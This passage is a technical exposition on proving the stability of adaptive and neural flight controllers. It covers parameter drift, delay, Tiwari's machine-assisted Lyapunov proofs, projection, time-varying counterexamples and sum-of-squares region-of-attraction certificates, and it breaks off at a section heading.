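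The time to failure depends strongly on the size of the disturbance and the delay. A disturbance of 0.2 shortens it to 27 minutes, while halving the delay lengthens it to about 21 hours. Sensor noise can also raise the gain. Noise that is too fast for the aircraft to follow, with a root-mean-square of 0.01, raises it by about 0.001 per second, enough to go from 5 to 14.5 in 2.6 hours.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) made this problem famous in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated a system that the controller's design treated as first-order, although it also contained a fast, well-damped second-order part. They applied a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while the feedback gain kept growing, until the loop became unstable. By hand calculation,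 the gain started at 0.65 and the loop becomes unstable above about 17. They found that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually cause instability, and that the time this took was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output. The scalar formula has the same dependence on $d$.

They also found a faster failure that requires no disturbance. A command at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the ignored dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, made the adaptive loop amplify its own error.

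Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. That conclusion was fair for the unmodified laws, but it may not hold for later ones. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, includes the Rohrs example among failures that have both an explanation and a remedy. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* lists drift as one of five instability mechanisms and gives conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five from a large region of starting states.

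*On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) showed that parameters can drift even with persistently exciting signals and arbitrarily small adaptation gains. Let $H$ be the transfer function from the effect of a parameter error to the tracking error. At frequencies where the real part of $H$ is positive, the tracking error lags by less than a quarter of a cycle and, on average, moves the parameter in the right direction; where the real part is negative, it moves the parameter in the wrong direction. For signals containing several frequencies, the adaptation is stable if the positive contributions, weighted by signal energy, exceed the negative ones. At the starting gains in the Rohrs example, the real part becomes negative above about 4.1 radians per second. The criterion applies only to slow adaptation in a loop that is already stable, so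 it would not cover an adaptive controller that must stabilize an unstable aircraft.

### Delay and unmodelled structure

Fast adaptation leaves little tolerance for delay. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a transport aircraft that had lost 25 per cent of its left wing. With an adaptation gain of $10^4$, the standard adaptive law tolerated a delay of only 0.004 seconds, which is less than the 0.01 seconds between updates in a flight computer that updates its commands 100 times a second. Adding a damping term to the law raised the tolerance to 0.010 seconds with a small weight and to 0.114 seconds with a weight ten times larger, but made tracking somewhat less accurate. *Optimal Control Modification for Robust Adaptation of Singularly Perturbed Systems*, a later paper by Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues, considers slow actuators.

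These tolerances come from particular simulations. It is harder to prove a theorem that covers every delay up to some limit. Matsutani and colleagues prove that an adaptive loop with projection stays bounded despite some unmodelled dynamics, whatever the aircraft's starting state. They then approximate a delay by dynamics of this kind, but they say the resulting condition essentially requires the aircraft to be stable without its controller. This excludes many of the aircraft that most need one. Engineers therefore also measure delay tolerance directly, as Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues did when they compared seven adaptive methods on a simulated transport aircraft.

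Flexible structure causes a similar problem because bending modes add their own lag. A controller can push the rigid aircraft in the right direction while feeding energy into wing bending that the proof does not include.

### A network that is accurate only in a region

A network approximates the unknown forces well only over the states that its basis functions cover. Radial basis functions, for instance, fade to zero away from their centres, so an aircraft outside the covered region gets almost no correction. The proof of an ultimate bound assumes that the approximation error is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ wherever the aircraft goes. The argument can easily become circular, using this error bound to show that the state stays in the covered region when the error bound itself depends on the state staying there.

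The derivation by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the approximation error is bounded when the states are bounded, and one step uses the stability of the adaptive law before the paper has proved it. A later theorem bounds the tracking error, but the bound depends on the largest value the network's basis functions reach during the flight. In their flight controller, these functions include the aircraft's rotation rates and control deflections, so the bound is finite only if the motion is already bounded.

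The proof can avoid this circularity by showing that there is no first moment at which the state leaves the region. In the earlier example, with $\bar\varepsilon = 0.3$, $\gamma = 10$ and a weight error of at most 1, the Lyapunov function can rise only when the tracking error is below 0.1, where its value is at most 0.055. If a flight starts with a tracking error of 0.5, the function starts at no more than 0.175, so the error can never exceed 0.59. The proof is therefore sound if the network is accurate for all errors up to 0.6 around every state the reference model visits. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit on the error is 3.2, and the engineer would have to show that the network is accurate over a region more than five times as wide. In either case, testing the network only along simulated flights would not be enough.

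### A machine-assisted proof for a neural flight controller

Even when the assumptions are explicit, somebody has to find a Lyapunov function. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), Ashish Tiwari of the research institute SRI International automated part of this search. Tiwari used simulation scripts from NASA to study the neural controller that Nguyen and colleagues had described. The controller belongs to the same family as the adaptive system that NASA flew on a modified F-15.

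The controller compares the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates with a reference model. A conventional part responds to the error and to its integral, and a network tries to cancel the effect of damage. Because the gain matrices are diagonal, Tiwari could treat the three axes separately. For one axis, let $e$ be the error, $z$ its integral, $f$ the unknown effect of damage and $L^{\mathsf T}\beta$ the network's output, with weights $L$ and basis functions $\beta$. Then

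$$\dot e = -K_p e - K_i z + \eta, \qquad \dot z = e, \qquad \eta = L^{\mathsf T}\beta - f,$$

$$\dot L = -\Gamma\beta\left(\frac{z}{K_i} + \frac{1 + 1/K_i}{K_p}\,e\right).$$

The quantity $\eta$ is the network's approximation error at that moment, whether from poor weights or an inadequate set of basis functions.

Tiwari's method, bounded verification, limits the search for a proof to expressions of a chosen form, called templates. The user supplies the form and the computer looks for the coefficients:

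- **Assumption:** $\eta^2 \le a$.
- **Guarantee:** $e^2 \le c$.
- **Lyapunov function:** $V = e^2 + bz^2$.

The proof then depends on whether positive numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ exist such that $\dot V < -\epsilon$ for all $e$, $z$ and $\eta$ with $\eta^2 \le a$ and $e^2 > c$. If they do, $V$ keeps falling while the error is too large. Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, the error must eventually return within its limit.

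QEPCAD solves problems of this form exactly by removing the "for all" and leaving polynomial conditions on the unknown coefficients. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that this is always possible for polynomial formulas, but the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Tiwari notes that models with as few as five variables can be too hard for automated tools, and that QEPCAD is unreliable in practice.

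### What Tiwari proved

With a bounded approximation error, $\eta^2 \le 1$, the solver returned $a = c = \epsilon = 1$ and $b = 10$. It follows that the error $e$ always eventually satisfies $e^2 \le 1$, meaning that it returns to within this limit after every excursion but does not necessarily stay there.

Tiwari then removed the assumption and asked whether the error falls below a fixed multiple of the approximation error. This condition failed in QEPCAD as stated, because $\dot V$ can come arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive $\epsilon$ works. A weaker version, which also allows the error to approach its limit without reaching it in finite time, succeeded with $e^2 \le 0.05\,\eta^2$.

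Neither proof uses the equation for $\dot L$, so both conclusions hold however the weights change. The proof with $\eta^2 \le 1$ assumes that the network learns well. In the other proof, the permitted error grows with the approximation error, so the guarantee would hold even if the network diverged. Tiwari verified only the conventional controller's resistance to a disturbance that happens to come from a network.

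The error limit is also too loose to give much protection. Rates in this model are in radians per second, so $e^2 \le 1$ allows an error of up to 57 degrees per second. In Tiwari's simulation, the damaged aircraft's roll rate stayed within 0.2 radians per second without adaptation, and Nguyen and colleagues called the same kind of response completely unacceptable. Assuming a smaller approximation error would give a smaller limit, but the proof does not establish what error the network achieves.

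An ordinary linear calculation gives a stronger guarantee for this part of the problem, because it bounds the error at every moment instead of showing only that the error repeatedly returns within a bound. If $\eta$ is treated as an outside signal, the equations describe a well-damped oscillator. If the oscillator starts at rest and $|\eta|$ never exceeds 1, the yaw error never exceeds 0.48 at the gains printed in the paper, and the limits for pitch and roll are lower.

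A separate analysis included the learning. Tiwari held the damage $f$ and the basis functions $\beta$ constant, which makes the whole system linear, and used QEPCAD to show that every root of its cubic characteristic polynomial has a negative real part. By hand, the polynomial is

$$s^3 + K_p s^2 + \left(K_i + \Gamma\beta^2\frac{1 + 1/K_i}{K_p}\right)s + \frac{\Gamma\beta^2}{K_i}.$$

The standard Routh test confirms stability for every nonzero $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ one root is zero, because the network stops learning and its weight stays constant. This exception is harmless, but the paper's statement doesn't exclude it.

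The constant $\beta$ is a much bigger limitation, which Tiwari acknowledges. In NASA's controller the basis functions are the rotation rates, control deflections and trim values, and the first two change in every manoeuvre. Proving stability for each constant value does not prove stability while the value changes. Tiwari's slides on the same work, *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, add that using the real basis functions creates an algebraic loop, in which the network's output depends on the control deflection, which depends on the network's output at the same instant. He left this loop out by keeping $\beta$ as an unknown symbol. The model also includes no delay, although Nguyen and colleagues found that the standard law could tolerate at most 0.004 seconds of delay at the adaptation gain Tiwari used in his simulations.

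### Checking the certificate by hand

Differentiating Tiwari's Lyapunov function gives

$$\dot V = -2K_p e^2 + 2(b - K_i)ez + 2e\eta.$$

The condition must hold for every $z$. Unless $b = K_i$, a large enough integral of the right sign makes the middle term positive and bigger than the others. The paper gives the gains $K_p = \sqrt2 K$ and $K_i = K^2$, with $K$ = 3.5, 2.5 and 2 for the three axes.

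| Axis | $K_p$ | $K_i$, and so the required $b$ | Lower limit on $c$ for $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 4.95 | 12.25 | 0.041 |
| Pitch | 3.54 | 6.25 | 0.080 |
| Yaw | 2.83 | 4 | 0.125 |

The printed value $b = 10$ fits none of them. In roll, for example, with an error of 2, an integral of $-5$ and a perfect network, $V$ rises at a rate of about 5.4 instead of falling. Changing $b$ to the values in the table makes the proof with $\eta^2 \le 1$ valid without changing the other coefficients. The factor of 0.05 in the proportional result is large enough for roll but too small for pitch and yaw. It must exceed 0.125 to work for all three axes.

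The solver most likely ran with different gains, $K_p = 5$ and $K_i = 10$. These make $b = 10$ correct and produce the exact condition Tiwari reports, $25c > 1$. With $\Gamma = 10^4$, they also produce two other constants in the slides, 1/2200 and 1210, which come from an attempt to bound the weights. These values are inferred from the arithmetic, as neither document states that the solver used them.

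Tiwari's attempt to bound the weights also fails. He added a term for the weight error to the Lyapunov function and showed that the extended function decreases whenever the tracking error is large. He claimed that, under that condition, the set of states where the function is below a given value is invariant. But the state can also reach the edge of this set with a small tracking error and a large weight error, where the function may be increasing.

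### When recursive least squares does not converge

Tiwari also examined indirect and hybrid controllers, which estimate the damaged aircraft's coefficients by recursive least squares, a standard algorithm that updates an estimate with each new measurement. Each measurement consists of a vector $\theta$ of known signals and an output $\theta^{\mathsf T}\Phi$, where $\Phi$ holds the unknown coefficients. The estimate starts at zero and should converge to $\Phi$ if the signals vary enough.

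If every $\theta$ is perpendicular to $\Phi$, every output is zero, as the initial estimate predicts. There is then no prediction error to learn from, and the estimate remains 100 per cent wrong after any number of measurements. An engineer looking at the flight data could easily miss this failure of persistent excitation, because the signals may still vary a great deal in all the other directions.

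To test whether the case was a coincidence that noise would soon remove, Tiwari added random fluctuations of 0.1 per cent to the signals. The estimate was still 10 per cent wrong after 10,000 measurements. More importantly, he found nearly perpendicular data in the actual NASA model, where the indirect and hybrid controllers were converging poorly.

Multiplying all the data by a large factor helped because recursive least squares gives some weight to its initial estimate, and larger data make that weight relatively smaller. Tiwari used factors of $10^5$ and $10^6$ in the flight simulations. But scaling adds no information, and with real sensors it would leave the estimate in the poorly excited direction more exposed to measurement noise.

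## Bounding the parameters, and why checking each fixed value is not enough

Parameter drift is harmful because nothing stops the gain from rising. The direct remedy is projection, which modifies the adaptive law to keep the parameters inside a chosen set. Adaptive controllers commonly use projection for this purpose, according to *Global Asymptotic Stability for General Linear MIMO Distributed Systems* (2018).

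### How projection works

Stopping the parameters abruptly at a limit would make the adaptive law discontinuous, so projection usually slows them gradually. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy, 2011) uses two convex sets, one inside the other. In the inner set, the adaptive law runs unchanged. Between the two boundaries, projection subtracts a fraction of any outward movement, which increases from zero at the inner boundary to one at the outer boundary. At the outer boundary, the parameters can only move along it or back inward.

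For a single gain $k$ with an inner limit of 9 and an outer limit of 10, their formula multiplies any upward rate by

$$1 - \frac{k^2 - 81}{19}, \qquad 9 < k \le 10.$$

At 9.5 the gain rises at about half its normal rate, and at 10 it stops. In the earlier drift example, the loop became unstable when the gain passed 14.5. With this projection, the gain rises slowly towards 10 and the loop stays stable.

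Projection also preserves the Lyapunov proof. The ideal parameters lie in the inner set, and because the sets are convex, removing an outward movement never takes the estimate further from them. The Lyapunov function therefore falls at least as fast as it would without projection. But the designer must know a set that contains the ideal parameters. For example, if damage raised the coefficient $a$ to 12, a gain held below 10 would never stabilise the aircraft.

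The set can be a ball, as in the flight control design of *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021), or a box with separate limits for each parameter, as in *Model Reference Adaptive Control Allocation for Constrained Systems with Guaranteed Closed Loop* (2019). Either one gives the engineer a bounded region to test and a limit on what the adaptive part can command. With $k \le 10$, the command $-kx$ is at most ten times the state. If a network has 20 radial basis functions of height 1 and a weight vector of length at most 0.05, its output can't exceed $0.05\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. An engineer can compare that number with the control authority left to the conventional controller.

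### The argument from a verified set

These bounds suggest a way to certify an adaptive controller with ordinary tools. Engineers could use frozen-time analysis, which checks stability with the changing parameters held constant, one value at a time. They would check the gain and phase margins at a fine grid of values across the projection set and rely on the margins to cover the values in between. The aircraft would then always be using a controller covered by these checks. Gain scheduling rests on similar reasoning.

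The premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because every controller in the set must work with every aircraft the designer has in mind. Suppose $a$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 4. Every gain in the set must then exceed 4. But a fixed gain of 5 would stabilise all these aircraft, so adaptation could at most improve performance. A wider set of gains, say 0 to 10, includes some that fail on some of the aircraft, and an adaptive controller may pass through them while it learns. *Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (Sung, Patil and Safonov, 2020) makes the same point about adaptive switching, which can briefly select a destabilising controller.

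Even if every fixed value passes, the conclusion does not follow.

### A growing solution with stable eigenvalues

The standard counterexample comes from a 1960 paper by Markus and Yamabe. It is the linear system $\dot x = A(t)x$ with

$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 + \tfrac32\cos^2 t & 1 - \tfrac32 \sin t\cos t \\ -1 - \tfrac32 \sin t \cos t & -1 + \tfrac32 \sin^2 t\end{pmatrix}.$$

At every $t$ the trace is $-0.5$ and the determinant is $0.5$, so the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + 0.5\lambda + 0.5 = 0$, which gives $-0.25 \pm 0.66i$. If the system is frozen at any instant, it is stable and its oscillations decay as $e^{-t/4}$.

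Yet one solution, given in *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method to obtain Floquet exponents* (2017), is

$$x(t) = e^{t/2}\begin{pmatrix} -\cos t \\ \sin t\end{pmatrix}.$$

To verify it, leave out the common factor $e^{t/2}$ and multiply by the first row of $A(t)$:

$$\cos t - \tfrac32\cos^3 t + \sin t - \tfrac32 \sin^2 t\cos t = \sin t - \tfrac12\cos t.$$

This is the derivative of the first component. The second row gives $\cos t + \tfrac12\sin t$, which also matches. In ten seconds this solution grows by a factor of 148, although the frozen eigenvalues suggest it would shrink to about 8 per cent of its initial size.

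Each frozen matrix has one direction in which the state momentarily grows, at rate 0.5, and a perpendicular direction in which it shrinks, at rate 1. The matrix also rotates the state, so in a frozen system the state soon leaves the growing direction. In the time-varying system, the growing direction rotates at the same speed as the state, so the state never leaves it.

The example works for a range of constants, not only $\tfrac32$. Vrabel (2019), in *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems*, replaces $\tfrac32$ by a constant $\beta$. The frozen eigenvalues have negative real parts for every $\beta$ between 0 and 2, but the system has growing solutions whenever $\beta$ exceeds 1. The frozen test can also wrongly indicate instability. In another of Vrabel's examples, one frozen eigenvalue reaches $+2$ during each cycle, but the system is exponentially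 stable.

### An oscillator that gains energy from its spring

A second example is closer to an aircraft. Let $x$ be a departure in angle of attack that obeys

$$\ddot x + 0.1\dot x + kx = 0,$$

where the stiffness $k$ is either 1 or 4. Feedback from an angle-of-attack sensor changes this stiffness, so an adaptive gain could move it. Both values are stable.

Now suppose the stiffness is low while $x$ moves away from zero and high while it returns. Without damping, if $x$ left zero at speed $v$, it would reach a distance $v$ and come back at speed $2v$. The damping reduces this factor of 2 to 1.78.

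| Stiffness | Speed after one half cycle, as a multiple of the starting speed | Duration of the half cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.85 | 3.1 s |
| Always 4 | 0.92 | 1.6 s |
| 1 on the way out, 4 on the way back | 1.78 | 2.3 s |
| 4 on the way out, 1 on the way back | 0.44 | 2.4 s |

After ten half cycles of the third pattern, or 23 seconds, the speed has grown by a factor of more than 300. Raising the stiffness at the greatest displacement adds energy to the spring, and lowering it at $x = 0$, where the spring is slack, removes none. The fourth pattern uses the same two values and damps the motion better than either fixed stiffness. A check of the values alone cannot distinguish these two patterns.

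Engineers have long known about this effect. Fivel (2022), in *Analysis of Linear Time-Varying & Periodic Systems*, notes that Meissner derived the equation for an oscillator with switched stiffness in 1918, while studying the side rods of locomotives. Tiwari's proof for constant basis functions is also a frozen-time analysis and has the same gap.

### One Lyapunov function for every value

The most robust fix is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases for every parameter value in the set. For linear systems $\dot x = A(\theta)x$, this usually means finding one positive definite matrix $P$ such that $A(\theta)^{\mathsf T}P + PA(\theta)$ is negative definite for every allowed $\theta$. The parameters may then change at any speed, because $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$ decreases whatever the current value of $\theta$.

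Sometimes this is easy. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* lists three matrices for its flight control simulation, labelled 152, 157 and 162. For all three, $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ falls at a rate of at least 0.91 per second. Since $\dot V$ depends linearly on the matrix, the same bound holds for every matrix interpolated between them. But these three matrices are close together and well damped.

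The oscillator is much harder. Take $V = \dot x^2 + 0.1x\dot x + 1.1x^2$, for which

$$\dot V = -0.1\dot x^2 + (2.19 - 2k)\,x\dot x - 0.1k\,x^2.$$

This is negative for every nonzero state when $|2.19 - 2k| < 0.2\sqrt k$, which holds for all $k$ from 1 to 1.2. Other quadratic functions can extend this range only slightly. A single quadratic function works for a whole range only if the square roots of the lowest and highest stiffness differ by less than the damping, so a range that starts at 1 must end below 1.21. Covering 1 to 4 would require damping above 1, more than ten times the oscillator's.

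Some of this strictness comes from the quadratic form. Dehghan (2014), in *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching with Piece-Wise Quadratic Functions*, points out that piecewise quadratic functions can completely characterise stability under arbitrary switching. They could add little for the oscillator, though, because the pumping pattern in the table already causes growth once the higher stiffness exceeds about 1.34. The main limitation of a common function is that it must allow for instantaneous changes, whether or not the adaptive law can make them.

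### Limits on how fast the parameters change

If changes are slow, the Lyapunov function can change with the parameter. For the oscillator, let

$$V = \dot x^2 + 0.1x\dot x + (k + 0.005)x^2, \qquad \dot V = -0.1\dot x^2 - (0.1k - \dot k)x^2.$$

The oscillator is therefore stable if the stiffness never rises faster than some fixed rate below 10 per cent per second. The stiffness can fall at any rate, but a rise from 1 to 4 must take at least 14 seconds.

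Slow-variation theorems generalise this calculation. Vrabel credits the best-known versions to Desoer, Coppel and Rosenbrock. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, by Mazenc and Malisoff, constructs Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems. In the linear case, $P$ is the solution of $A^{\mathsf T}P + PA = -I$ for each frozen matrix $A$. The derivative of $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$ is then $-x^{\mathsf T}x + x^{\mathsf T}\dot Px$, where the second term comes from the change in $A$, so $V$ still falls if the norm of $\dot P$ stays below 1.

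The Markus and Yamabe matrix shows how much caution this adds. Let the matrix turn at $s$ radians per second instead of 1. At zero angle the solution is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 3.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the norm of $\dot P$ is $6.18s$, so the theorem guarantees stability for $s$ below 0.16. The exact answer is available here, because the equations have constant coefficients in axes that turn with the matrix. The system is stable when $(1-s)^2 > \tfrac12$, that is, below 0.29 or above 1.71 radians per second. The theorem gives up a little less than half of the slow range and says nothing about the fast one.

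For the oscillator, the changing Lyapunov function also allows occasional fast changes in stiffness. At constant stiffness $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.095 per second, and a jump to a higher stiffness multiplies it by no more than the ratio of the two values. A jump from 1 to 4 can therefore multiply $V$ by up to 4, and $V$ then takes up to about 15 seconds to fall back to its earlier value. If the stiffness alternates between 1 and 4, the switches must be more than about 7 seconds apart on average.

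This is an average dwell time, a concept that *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems having stable and unstable subsystems* (2009) credits to Morse and Hespanha. The general theorem, stated in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023), uses a separate Lyapunov function for each mode. Dwell time suits a controller that chooses from a short list of gains. A damaged aircraft may leave only seconds for adaptation, so the wait between switches may be too long.

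Linear parameter-varying analysis handles many parameters with known limits on both their values and their rates. It looks for a matrix $P(\theta)$ such that

$$A(\theta)^{\mathsf T}P(\theta) + P(\theta)A(\theta) + \sum_i \dot\theta_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial\theta_i}$$

is negative definite for every allowed combination of $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$. The oscillator's function is a one-parameter case. The price is computation, because trying only the extreme values and rates of ten parameters makes $4^{10}$ cases, more than a million. A network with 1,441 adaptive weights is far out of reach of this direct check.

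### Why an adaptive law is harder than a schedule

For a gain schedule, physics often limits how fast the parameter can change. Suppose the oscillator's stiffness grows with the square of airspeed. For the stiffness to rise by 10 per cent per second at 200 metres per second, the aircraft would have to accelerate forwards at about 1 g. An airliner cannot do that in level flight, so the slow-variation condition holds, and the engineer can establish this without knowing how the controller behaves.

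An adaptive law such as $\dot k = \gamma x e$ places no such limit on $\dot k$. With $\gamma = 10$ and both signals at 0.2, the gain changes by 0.4 per second, four times what the oscillator allows at $k = 1$. Projection keeps $k$ within a set but leaves $\dot k$ unchanged in the set's interior. To bound the rate, the engineer must first bound the state and the tracking error, but the stability proof was supposed to establish those bounds. The timing of the gain changes could also cause instability, because the law, like the pumping pattern, changes the gain in response to the same motion that the gain affects.

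Pumping the oscillator requires a stiffness that repeatedly rises and falls. If an adaptive law can only raise the stiffness, and projection keeps it between 1 and 4, then these changes can increase $V$ by at most a factor of 4 over the whole flight, and the damping eventually makes the oscillation die out.

Sung and colleagues extend frozen-time analysis to loops of this kind. Earlier theorems assumed that the loop is linear, that every frozen version of it is stable and that consecutive versions differ little. Adaptive switching can violate all three assumptions. The new condition limits the average variation over a window of steps instead of the largest single change. In one simulation, the loop exceeded an older criterion's limit of 0.0913 per step most of the time, but the new condition still proved that the loop was stable.

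The guarantee was very loose, however. It allowed the output to reach 6,266 times the largest input in one example, and 79,129 times in another whose frozen loops were often unstable. These finite bounds prove stability in the mathematical sense, but an aircraft would break up long before its output reached them.

### Using the bounded set inside a proof

In *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited*, Miller (2017) studies a linear plant whose constant, unknown coefficients lie in a known convex, bounded set. At each time step, the controller makes the smallest change to its coefficient estimate that would explain the latest measurement, then projects the result onto the set. It treats the estimate as correct and chooses gains that would give the closed loop prescribed eigenvalues, a method called pole placement.

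As a result, every frozen version of the closed loop has the same stable eigenvalues, as in the Markus and Yamabe example. Miller therefore has to show that the estimates cannot keep moving quickly. The proof, without disturbances, goes as follows:

1. The squared parameter error never increases, and it falls by at least half of $e^2/\|\phi\|^2$ at each step, where $e$ is the prediction error and $\phi$ collects recent inputs and outputs.
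2. Since the squared error cannot fall below zero, the sum of all the terms $e^2/\|\phi\|^2$ is at most twice its starting value.
3. Each parameter change is no larger than $|e|/\|\phi\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total movement over $T$ steps is then at most a constant times $\sqrt T$.
4. The average movement per step therefore tends to zero, and a slow-variation lemma by Kreisselmeier gives exponential stability.

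Miller's simulated plant illustrates the third step. The true coefficients were $(2, 3, 1, -2)$ and the initial estimate was $(1, 2, 0.5, -3.5)$, so the squared error started at 4.5 and the estimate's total movement over $T$ steps is at most $3\sqrt T$. That is an average of up to 0.3 per step over 100 steps, but only 0.03 over 10,000. The proof doesn't have to assume a limit on how fast the estimate changes, because the estimator's Lyapunov function provides one.

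Disturbances need a separate argument, since a large one can ruin a good estimate. Miller divides time into intervals. The signals are at most a fixed multiple of the disturbance on intervals where it is large compared with $\phi$, and the slow-variation argument still works where it is small. The combined bound has the same form as Shahab and Miller's, without their constant offset, and does not require persistent excitation. Again, the proof shows that the constant exists but does not give its value.

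Using a convex set also involves a strong assumption, that the designer knows which direction the controls act. Pole placement must be possible for every model in the set, so for a first-order plant the control effectiveness can never be zero. Because the set is convex, the control effectiveness must then have the same sign throughout the set.

### Freezing the parameter only in the proof

Miller's main theorem assumes a constant plant. Chen and Astolfi, in *Adaptive Control for Systems with Time-Varying Parameters*, allow the plant to keep changing at any speed. They observe that projection alone can keep the error bounded in this case but cannot guarantee that it goes to zero. As before, the reason is that the Lyapunov function measures the distance from the estimate to a moving parameter.

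Their method, congelation of variables, measures the distance to an unknown constant instead. The scalar regulator $u = -kx$, $\dot k = \gamma x^2$ benefits without any redesign. Let $a(t)$ vary arbitrarily between fixed limits, with highest value $a_{\max}$, and set $k^* = a_{\max} + 3$ in the proof. Then

$$\dot V = (a(t) - k^*)x^2 \le -3x^2,$$

with no term in $\dot a$, and Barbalat's lemma takes $x$ to zero as before. The guarantee on the transient does get worse. For $\gamma = 10$, $x(0) = 1$ and $k(0) = 0$, the best limit on $x$ rises from 1.18 when $a_{\max} = 2$ to 2.7 when $a_{\max} = 8$.

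Most systems need extra damping. Chen and Astolfi's first example is $\dot x = \theta(t)x^2 + u$, where $\theta$ stays within a known distance $\delta$ of an unknown constant. Their controller is

$$u = -\left(c + \frac{\delta}{2\epsilon}\right)x - \frac{\epsilon\delta}{2}x^3 - \hat\theta x^2,$$

with positive design constants $c$ and $\epsilon$. The terms containing $\delta$ outweigh the effect of the variation, and $\hat\theta$ adapts to the constant part. They compare this with a circuit that may contain a resistor of 50, 100 or 150 ohms, each fluctuating by 10 ohms. A fixed robust controller designed around 100 ohms must tolerate a deviation of 60, whereas theirs needs damping for only 10. When the controller measures only the output, the method also requires a strong minimum-phase property, which rules out an altitude loop whose response first goes the wrong way.

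In *Periodic Adaptive Stabilization of Rapidly Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Simard, Nielsen and Miller (2019) drop the minimum-phase requirement. They start from a gain-scheduled controller that is stable under arbitrarily fast changes in a measured variable, then replace the measurement with an estimate that the controller updates every period by injecting a small probing signal. They prove exponential stability even with repeated jumps, provided the jumps are a minimum time apart. But the plant's matrices must be known functions of a single unknown number, whereas damage to an aircraft usually changes several coefficients at once. The control must also act directly on the rate of change of the measured output.

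## Sum-of-squares estimates of the region of attraction

Tiwari's search for a Lyapunov function relied on an exact algebraic solver, which can fail on models with as few as five variables. Sum-of-squares programming looks for the same kind of function numerically and can handle somewhat larger models. Flight control researchers use it mainly to estimate how large an upset an aircraft can recover from.

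### Stable at trim and still lost

A stable linear system returns to trim from every starting state, but an aircraft has nonlinear dynamics and may return only from nearby states. At large angles of attack, the wings stall and the control surfaces lose effectiveness, and rapid rotation about one axis produces moments about another. These effects are negligible close to trim, so eigenvalues and stability margins describe the motion well there. A violent gust or a mishandled manoeuvre can take the aircraft to a state where the nonlinear effects dominate.

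Take a single departure $x$ from trim that obeys

$$\dot x = -3x + 2x^2 + x^3 = -x(1-x)(3+x).$$

For small $x$ the first term dominates and the disturbance decays at a rate of 3. The system also has equilibria at $x = 1$ and $x = -3$, and beyond those points it diverges. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to trim, is $-3 < x < 1$. A linear analysis cannot find these limits, because it would give the same decay rate if the upper limit were 100 instead of 1.

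The boundary of the region of attraction usually has no formula when the system has several states. Engineers can bound the region from inside with a Lyapunov function and from outside with simulations that diverge.

### Conditions on the Lyapunov function

Let the closed loop be $\dot x = f(x)$ with trim at zero, and let $\Omega_c$ be the set of states where $V(x) \le c$. As before, $V$ is zero at trim and positive everywhere else. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, add two conditions:

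- $\Omega_c$ is bounded.
- $\nabla V \cdot f < 0$ at every point of $\Omega_c$ except trim.

Every flight that starts in $\Omega_c$ then stays there and returns to trim. The region has to be a complete level set of $V$, because a flight could start in some other region where $V$ decreases and drift out of it.

The second condition applies only inside $\Omega_c$, which is awkward for a solver. The remedy is a multiplier $s(x)$ that is never negative. Suppose that for all $x$, without restriction,

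$$-(c - V)\,s - \nabla V\cdot f \ge 0.$$

Inside $\Omega_c$ the first term is zero or negative, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ cannot be positive. Outside, the first term is zero or positive and can offset an increase in $V$. Subtracting a small multiple of $|x|^2$ from the left-hand side makes the decrease strict.

Checking whether a polynomial in many variables is ever negative is very hard. Searching for a way to write it as a sum of squares is much easier, and finding one proves that the polynomial is never negative. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search can fail even when the aircraft is safe.

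### The example by hand

For the one-state system, try $V = x^2$ and $s = mx^2$, where $m$ is a positive number to be chosen. The left-hand side becomes

$$(6 - mc)\,x^2 - 4x^3 + (m-2)\,x^4 = \begin{pmatrix} x & x^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 - mc & -2 \\ -2 & m - 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ x^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite, that is, has no negative eigenvalue. That requires $m > 2$ and $(6 - mc)(m-2) \ge 4$. The largest possible level is $c = 1$, reached at $m = 4$, where the polynomial is $2(x - x^2)^2$. This proves that the system recovers from every start between $-1$ and $1$.

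The true region is twice as long. No quadratic $V$ can do better here, because its level sets extend equally far on both sides of trim, but a quartic can:

$$V = 3x^4 + 16x^3 + 26x^2, \qquad s = \tfrac16 x^2(3x^2 + 10x + 11), \qquad c = 45.$$

Multiplying out confirms that

$$-(45 - V)\,s - \frac{dV}{dx}f = \tfrac16\bigl[x(1-x)(x+3)(3x+7)\bigr]^2.$$

The set $V < 45$ is the interval from $-3$ to $1$, so this certificate covers the whole region of attraction. Finding the quartic took some effort, but a reader can check it with school algebra.

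### Semidefinite programming and the V-s iteration

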